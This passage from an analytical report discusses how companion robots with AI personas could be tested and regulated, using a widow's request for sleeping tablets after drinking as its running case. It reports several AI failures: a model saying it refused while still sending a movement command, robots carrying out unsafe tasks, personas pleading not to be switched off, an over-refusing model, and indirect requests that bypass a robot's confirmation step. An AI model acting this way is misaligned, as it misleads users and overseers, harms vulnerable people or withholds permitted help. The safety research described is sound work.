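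艾 argues that the U1's whole business depends on attachment, because the company earns more when users are lonelier and less able to leave. If so, the ban on inducing dependence conflicts with the product itself, not just with a few badly written replies. 陈松青, an analyst quoted in 羊城晚报's *仅限成年人购买及使用，“机器人伴侣”的目标受众到底是谁？* (2026), likewise thinks UBTech is selling emotional compensation, and suggests that makers recommend reasonable hours of use and avoid overly human-like interactions late at night.

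The criticism is strongest for apps that charge by the month. A U1 buyer pays for the robot upfront, and UBTech keeps that money even if the robot goes unused. But a company that hopes to sell upgrades, new characters or a second robot still benefits when owners become attached. Regulators could test the claim by asking UBTech how it measures success. A team rewarded for longer daily conversations would have a reason to encourage dependence, even if the company's ethics committee advised against it.

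### Gaps in the law on embodied AI

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether law in the US, EU and UK is ready for AI systems that act in the physical world. It sorts the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and counts unhealthy relationships between people and robots among the social risks. It concludes that rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks, partly because safety tests for conventional machines are poorly suited to systems that keep learning.

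They recommended mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability, more safety research, and industry-led standards, which can be ready sooner than legislation. They also warned that careless new laws could make matters worse, since the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation already overlap in confusing ways.

Some of the gaps have narrowed since. New York and California now regulate companion conversations, and from next week the EU's liability rules will cover software and diagnosed psychological harm. But the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. China, which Perlo and colleagues left out of their analysis, has gone furthest in regulating relationships with AI. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's measures for unclear definitions and for not specifying clearly enough which companies they regulate. They want separate duties for direct and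 indirect providers, which would help when one firm supplies the model, another the persona and a third the robot.

Mandatory testing has advanced least. For companions, the closest thing to it is the safety assessment that China requires at launch. The assessment covers training data, responses to users in crisis, hours of use, protection of minors and older people, and complaints. None of the listed items covers how the persona moves a robot's body, although a regulator could ask about this under a final clause on other important matters.

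## Testing a companion robot beyond its text

Researchers can cheaply test a companion chatbot's text thousands of times, and a bad answer in a test cannot injure anyone. Tests of a companion robot's physical behavior are slower and come from separate fields, such as robotics, elder care and product safety. No published procedure appears to combine these tests for a robot with a persona.

### What the newest text tests measure

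*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents one of the broadest text tests so far. In the test, one language model plays a user, a second plays the companion, and a third judges whether the companion behaved harmfully.

The researchers started from 13 categories of harm. Some, such as hate speech, apply to any chatbot, while others, such as manipulation, control and disregard for the user's feelings, arise within a relationship. A model divided the categories into 135 specific behaviours, which the researchers checked by hand. They then built 1,300 settings, each with a user, a companion suited to that user and a situation likely to bring out one of the behaviours. The simulated user is instructed to press for that behaviour, but the companion model receives only its character description and the conversation.

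Ten models went through conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Unsafe conversations, one turn | Unsafe conversations, seven turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten | 9.8% | 28.1% |

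Longer conversations give a companion more chances to fail, so the increase does not show that replies become riskier as a conversation goes on. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of the seven-turn conversations would contain a failure, far more than the researchers found. Still, a one-turn test would have missed 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, because their first unsafe reply came after the opening one.

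A model with a good overall score can also do poorly on relationship topics. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average failure rate, 3.8%, but failed in 27% of the conversations on infidelity, a category that includes professing love for someone else.

The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.95). The choice of model to simulate the user matters more, as the overall failure rate on the sample ranged from 5% to 19% across the four models tested. The scores are therefore useful for comparing companions under pressure, but they do not estimate how often real users encounter these harms. The judge also checks only for the behaviour that the setting targets, so a companion could pass while doing something else wrong.

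*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which lists 14 user behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. The paper lists 35 harms separately, including distress, dependency and loss of autonomy, because someone can be attached to a companion without being harmed.

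Annotators applied both lists to 114 real conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one overreliance behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations and at least one harm in 10.5%. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion. Because companion products are meant to be used this way, that behaviour alone is weak evidence of risk.

The researchers then tried to detect the 14 behaviours automatically with three open models. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one detector met the researchers' standard. No detector found any case of the other two, compulsively returning to the AI and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are among the most worrying signs, but they were the rarest, with six examples between them.

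The good detectors would do worse in a real product. The researchers tested them on one positive example for every four negative ones, but users deferred to the AI on emotional questions in only 87 of about 12,700 messages. If a detector caught 93% of the cases in the test and 93% of its alarms were correct, about three in four of its alarms would be false at the natural rate. The true share might be lower, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult.

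Conversations also leave out most of a user's life. Half of the donated histories with usable dates covered a few hours or less. A transcript does not show whether a user has stopped seeing friends unless they mention it. Neither study recorded any physical actions by a companion.

### Sleeping tablets after drinking

Suppose a woman whose husband died two months ago has drunk most of a bottle of wine. At 11 p.m., she tells her companion robot that she cannot face another night awake and asks it to bring her sleeping tablets from the bathroom. Combining alcohol and sleeping tablets can slow breathing dangerously. She may only want to sleep, or she may be thinking of ending her life, and the robot cannot tell which from her request.

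The persona replies that it is sorry, that nights are often the hardest part of grief, and that it will stay with her. A judge who reads only this reply could easily pass it as kind and harmless. But the language model has also issued a command to fetch the tablets, and the robot puts the bottle in her hand.

A robot that responded well would leave the tablets where they are, stay with her, ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide, and offer to call someone she trusts or a crisis line. If she had already taken some, it would call emergency services. Only refusing would not be enough, because she might get up and fetch the tablets herself while unsteady on her feet.

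The table shows what each kind of test could establish about this case.

| Test | What testers use | What counts as a pass | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | A simulated user and a judge | The reply is kind and responds to the danger | Everything the robot does |
| Choice of action | Written scenes and a list of robot commands | No fetch command after drinking, but normal help with safe requests | Whether the robot does what the model chose |
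| Speech and movement | Synchronised recordings of speech, commands and joints | After a refusal, the tablets stay out of her reach | Words and movements that agree on the wrong action |
| Simulation | A virtual robot and many virtual homes | The tablets stay put across different rooms, wordings and sensor faults | Real touch and real people |
| Contact | A dummy with force sensors | Forces stay within limits for a frail adult, and the robot stays upright | How a person reacts |
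| Supervised sessions | Volunteers or actors, an empty bottle and a supervisor with a stop button | People understand the refusal and can stop the robot | Attachment, and what happens in private |
| Months at home | Consenting households, logs and interviews | No dangerous fetches, and no growing isolation or neglect of warnings | Rare events |
| Retesting | The earlier tests, run on the changed product | No hazard has become more likely | Changes between tests |
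| Incident reporting | Robot logs and reports from people | The maker learns of every dangerous fetch and corrects the cause | Events that nobody notices or reports |

### Choice of action

A tester can examine a model's decisions without a robot by giving the model a scene, a list of commands and a request, then recording which command it chooses. ASIMOV and the study by Azeem and colleagues used related methods for household hazards. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) applied the approach to patient care in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They described a hospital room and 11 robot skills to 72 models, then gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another patient's medicine.

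The models' responses broke medical ethics rules in 54.4% of cases on average. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights, a difference that matters to makers that want to run the persona on the robot itself. The models refused plausible-sounding requests, such as changing the settings on a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning for nearly all the models, so some might do better with it on.

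Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every harmful instruction as a similar harmless one, to catch models that refuse everything. The tablet test needs a harmless version too, in which the woman is sober, it is her usual bedtime and her doctor has prescribed the tablets. A robot sold to help with medicine should bring them in that case.

Their instructions were harmful in themselves, whereas her request becomes dangerous because of the wine. *GrandGuard* (2026), a text benchmark with 10,404 labelled items about older chatbot users, comes closer to her case because it includes ordinary-looking requests made unsafe by the user's age. To pass, a reply must acknowledge the specific risk and avoid the harm. A tablet test could vary whether the warning sign appears in her request, in a remark an hour earlier, or only in the camera's view of the empty bottle.

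A model's refusals in text are a poor guide to what it does with a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the type of control.

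Refusals stayed at 18% even when the researchers told the models what the objects were, so missing information does not explain the drop. In one set of physical trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia 21 times and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those trials. The researchers used only five tasks with one wording for each, so the exact percentages could change in a larger test, but the gap is too large to ignore. Makers therefore have to test the model through the same controls it will use in the product.

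### When the words and the movement disagree

A robot can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports a case of this from a test with simulated sensor readings. A person was 0.6 metres from the robot, where the rules capped its speed at 30%. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, sent a command to move at 50% while replying that it had rejected the request.

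The fault can also lie in the software between the model and the motors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, found unrequested movements in all four commercial robots they tested. When they asked Unitree's G1 humanoid for code containing the name "straight_punch", the language model correctly treated this as a request for text, but the next piece of software matched the name to a stored movement, and the robot threw a punch. With a similar fault, a companion robot that replied "I won't fetch your tablets" could start fetching them because of that sentence.

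A refusal can come too late even if every part of the robot works. Suppose the woman asks for the tablets and mentions the wine only after the robot has set off. The cloud models that Bajrami and colleagues tested typically took 4.4 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command when given the full conversation history. A robot moving at half a metre per second would cover two to three metres in that time and might already be holding the bottle when the persona refuses.

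If the software treats the refusal only as speech, the robot will still deliver the tablets. If the refusal makes it freeze, it may stop next to her with the bottle in its gripper. Testers should therefore mention the wine at several points (before the robot leaves, on its way, after it has picked up the bottle and when it is within her reach) and judge each test by where the tablets end up.

The movement model also needs a reliable way to cancel a task. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models with instructions based on false premises. The models completed fewer tasks than usual but often still moved towards the target. A robot that heads for the bathroom cabinet after a refusal might do no harm, but the refusal has clearly not stopped its movement.

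Testers should not fail a robot for every mismatch between its words and its body. *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026) points out that people mismatch the two on purpose, for instance in affectionate irony, and a persona may do the same. A smile during a mock complaint is harmless. Consistency does not make a robot safe either, since one that cheerfully says "here are your tablets" as it hands them over is consistent but still dangerous.

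### Simulated homes and instrumented dummies

Simulation lets a maker repeat the tablet request in thousands of homes, with different cabinets, lighting and wording. It seems to predict a model's choices fairly well. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, models that steered the robot's grippers refused 19% of the time in simulation and 18% on the real robot. The difference was larger when models controlled the joints directly, with refusal rates of 31% in simulation and 41% on the real robot.

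The position of objects can make an ordinary movement unsafe. *SafeRelBench* (2026) has 507 simulated household tasks, 248 of which depend on what an object rests on, contains or stands near. In the woman's bathroom, a robot reaching for a glass of water might spill an open bottle of tablets onto the floor, where a child or a dog could find them.

The pass mark has to count unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous actions. In a simulation by Bajrami and colleagues, one locally run model never broke a safety rule, but it did so by refusing 62% of commands. A companion robot that refuses to fetch anything would never bring a user tablets she shouldn't have, but it also couldn't help her with safe requests to fetch things.

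A simulator is much less reliable for touch, because it can only approximate how skin, clothing and silicone deform. Testers can instead seat a dummy with force sensors in a chair and have the robot approach, reach out and withdraw. Someone who has been drinking may lurch forward or hang on to the robot's arm, so the tests should include a dummy that slumps across the robot's path and pulls on its arm. Force limits for healthy adults are only a starting point for frail users.

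Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on security, standards or social and ethical questions. But even a thorough contact test would pass a robot that gently handed a user tablets that could harm them.

### Supervised sessions with people

Tests with dummies can't show whether people will misunderstand a robot, so the next tests need people. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) describes a careful way to begin. Health professionals first identified what could go wrong when a robot guided older adults through balance and chair-standing tests. Four older people then tried the prototype before the main study, and an occupational therapist supervised the whole evaluation.

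The choice of participants matters as much as the supervision. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports that ten users, all aged 20 to 30, rated its language-model system highest for safety and trust. Their ratings show that these young adults felt safe with the robot, but don't establish that it would be safe for a resident with poor balance.

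An actor with an empty bottle can play a drunk, grieving user, including the slurred speech and a change of mind halfway through. It would be wrong to get a grieving person drunk for the test. Bereaved volunteers could separately watch a recording and say whether they would have understood the robot's refusal and accepted its offer of a call. These tests would not show how someone responds at home to a companion she has talked to every night since the funeral.

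### Testing attachment without exploiting it

Some harms appear only after a bond has formed. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm from a single reply, harm that builds up over a conversation, and long-term harm that changes a person's feelings and what they expect from others. People may not notice long-term harm because the changed feelings seem like their own, and a satisfaction survey would not detect it either.

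To find out whether a bereaved woman would follow her robot's bad advice after six months, researchers would have to let her become attached to a product that might harm her. The strongest objection to such a study is that it could cause the injury it is meant to measure. But if nobody runs one, customers will form the same bonds with no researcher watching, no agreed plan for stopping and no one comparing their experiences.

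It would be fairer to begin with people who already have a companion. Researchers could follow current robot owners, and app users who were going to buy a robot anyway, to avoid creating new attachments for the experiment. These people differ from the general public, so the results would not show how a robot affects someone who has never wanted a companion.

Later trials could give robots to new users in stages, with the ability to fetch medicine switched off. People in acute grief or at risk of suicide should not be in the first groups, but the research needs to include them eventually because companies already market companions to lonely and bereaved people. They could join once the robot has done well with other users, with a clinician who knows them and can end the trial.

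Participants also need to be free to leave. Someone who has grown fond of a robot may stay in a harmful study to avoid losing it, especially if the persona asks them to stay. A researcher should therefore check on participants regularly, in person or by phone, without the robot present. They should know before they join how the study will end and whether they can keep the character afterwards, for instance in an app.

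A trial can safely test whether a robot's persona would delay people from switching it off in a real emergency. Participants could agree in advance to receive a practice recall notice at an unannounced time. Researchers would then measure how long they take to switch the robot off and whether they ask the persona first. The experiments in which a robot pleads to stay on have lasted minutes, so a drill after six months would show whether a longer bond makes people slower to act. Researchers should explain the drill immediately afterward so that nobody is left grieving for the robot.

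The monitoring can also do harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a false alarm may interrupt a relationship that the user finds supportive, so they want stronger evidence for more intrusive interventions. Taking away a participant's robot, for example, requires much more evidence than asking how she is. The recordings may also capture relatives and visitors, who need their own chance to refuse.

### How many trials are enough

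Rachman and colleagues' example of a robot that is right 99% of the time gives 100 errors in 10,000 movements. Suppose a maker wants to show that its robot mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests like the one for tablets. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, n has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

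n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001, this gives 29,956, or about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 47,400 in total. At five minutes each on a physical robot, 30,000 trials would take 2,500 hours. Sun and colleagues ran 864 physical trials. Even with no failures, that many trials would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 290.

The trials also have to test the dangerous request itself. If that request comes up once in a million movements, a robot that brings the tablets every time adds only one error per million to its overall record. A maker that advertises a very low error rate per movement may therefore not know how its robot responds to this request.

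The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about the next, but failures often come in clusters. Bajrami and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini through the same session of 100 commands five times with its full history, and it broke the safety rules 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 times. A tester who ran only one of these sessions would have had a three in five chance of seeing no violations.

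Homes create similar clusters. If a robot misreads one woman's slurred speech on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. Statisticians allow for this with an approximate formula for the effective number of trials:

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of trials, m is the number in each home, and ρ measures how alike the results within a home are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If ρ is only 0.01, 30,000 trials in 30 homes, with 1,000 in each, give about as much information as 2,700 independent trials. Spreading the same 30,000 trials over 3,000 homes, with ten in each, raises that to about 27,500. Testing with more kinds of homes and users therefore helps far more than repeating the test in the same few homes.

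The calculation is even less reliable because personas change. Each owner shapes the robot's character and fills its memory, so two robots of the same model may respond differently to the same words. Successes recorded before a software update are evidence about an older version of the product.

### Persona and body, separately or together

Testing the persona and the robot separately is cheaper and makes the cause of a fault easier to find. Li and colleagues gave their persona its questionnaires without the robot, and a robot maker can measure the forces of every stored movement without a persona. Separate tests also suit an industry in which one company supplies the persona and another the robot.

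Some faults appear only when the language model and the movement software run together. Of the 1,388 mismatches that Huang and colleagues classified, 78 arose because the movement software misread a correct answer from the language model. Testing the text and the motors separately would have missed these 78. In another 1,240 cases, the language model had added a goal that the user never expressed, such as dancing after a remark about music.

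Results for the same robot varied widely by persona. The researchers tested Booster's K1 robot with six personas, each with 19 available actions, and found no mismatches with Gentle Ella and 140 with Alien Weirdo. They used an automated search for inputs that would make the robots fail, so the counts do not measure how often mismatches happen in ordinary conversation. Still, the difference between personas means that a maker cannot test one and assume the others are safe.

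A company with ten personas and three bodies would have 30 combinations to test, and every owner who edits a character creates another. Separate software that approves physical actions would make this manageable. If no persona can move medicine without that software's approval, the maker can concentrate its 30,000 trials on the software and run a smaller set on each combination to check that nothing bypasses it. The smaller set is essential because Unitree's Go2 robot dog normally asks for confirmation before a forward jump, yet Huang and colleagues found indirect requests that made it jump without confirmation.

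The simplest safeguard is a robot that never handles medicine. This wouldn't change what the robot says, and it would disappoint owners who bought it partly for help with their medication. A locked dispenser that releases only the prescribed dose would limit the harm, though one dose can still be dangerous after heavy drinking.

### Retesting after a change

The tests a maker has to repeat depend on what it has changed. A new hand or a heavier battery calls for new contact and fall tests. A new language model or persona means repeating the tests of action choice, agreement and simulation, plus some trials on the real robot. If the new persona is more affectionate, the maker should also monitor whether people at home become more attached to the robot, which a short run of automated tests cannot measure.

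Small changes to the software around the model can also affect safety. When Bajrami and colleagues shortened the conversation history that each model received, GPT-4o-mini's safety violations nearly doubled, from 3.8 to 7.2 per session. But the same change lowered the combined count of other mistakes, such as skipped checks and needless refusals, for all three cloud models, including GPT-4o-mini, so a maker that looked only at that count would have missed the increase in safety violations.

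A companion's memory changes every day, without any update from the maker. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a test design that suits this problem. The researchers let simulated household agents gather experience on 269 harmless tasks, then test them on 269 hazardous ones. For the woman's robot, a tester could load six months of memories in which she asks for one tablet every night at eleven and the robot brings it. The test would show whether the robot follows that routine despite signs that she has been drinking.

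### Reporting incidents

Even after thorough testing, some rare failures will appear only once customers have the robots. If 10,000 robots each receive one dangerous request a year and fail on 1 in 10,000 of them, the maker should expect about one dangerous fetch a year. A single owner could not recognise a pattern, so somebody has to collect cases from all owners.

A useful incident report shows what the robot heard, which action the model chose, what the motors did, and which versions of the model and persona were running. Reports should cover near misses as well as injuries, because a robot can fail without anyone being hurt.

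She may be the person least likely to report the incident. She might not remember the evening, might feel ashamed, or might want to protect the companion that has comforted her since her husband died. The robot should therefore log any attempt to fetch medicine automatically, and relatives and ambulance crews should be able to report an incident without her account. Because the log would also record one of the worst nights of her life, the maker could limit the intrusion by keeping the audio on the robot and sending only the commands and software versions unless she agrees to share more.

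A robot maker should also report the finding to the company that supplied the language model. Repairing the teddy bear Kumma did not fix a similar fault in another company's toy. If several robots use the model that sent the woman's robot to the bathroom, their makers need to know about the problem before their customers make the same request.
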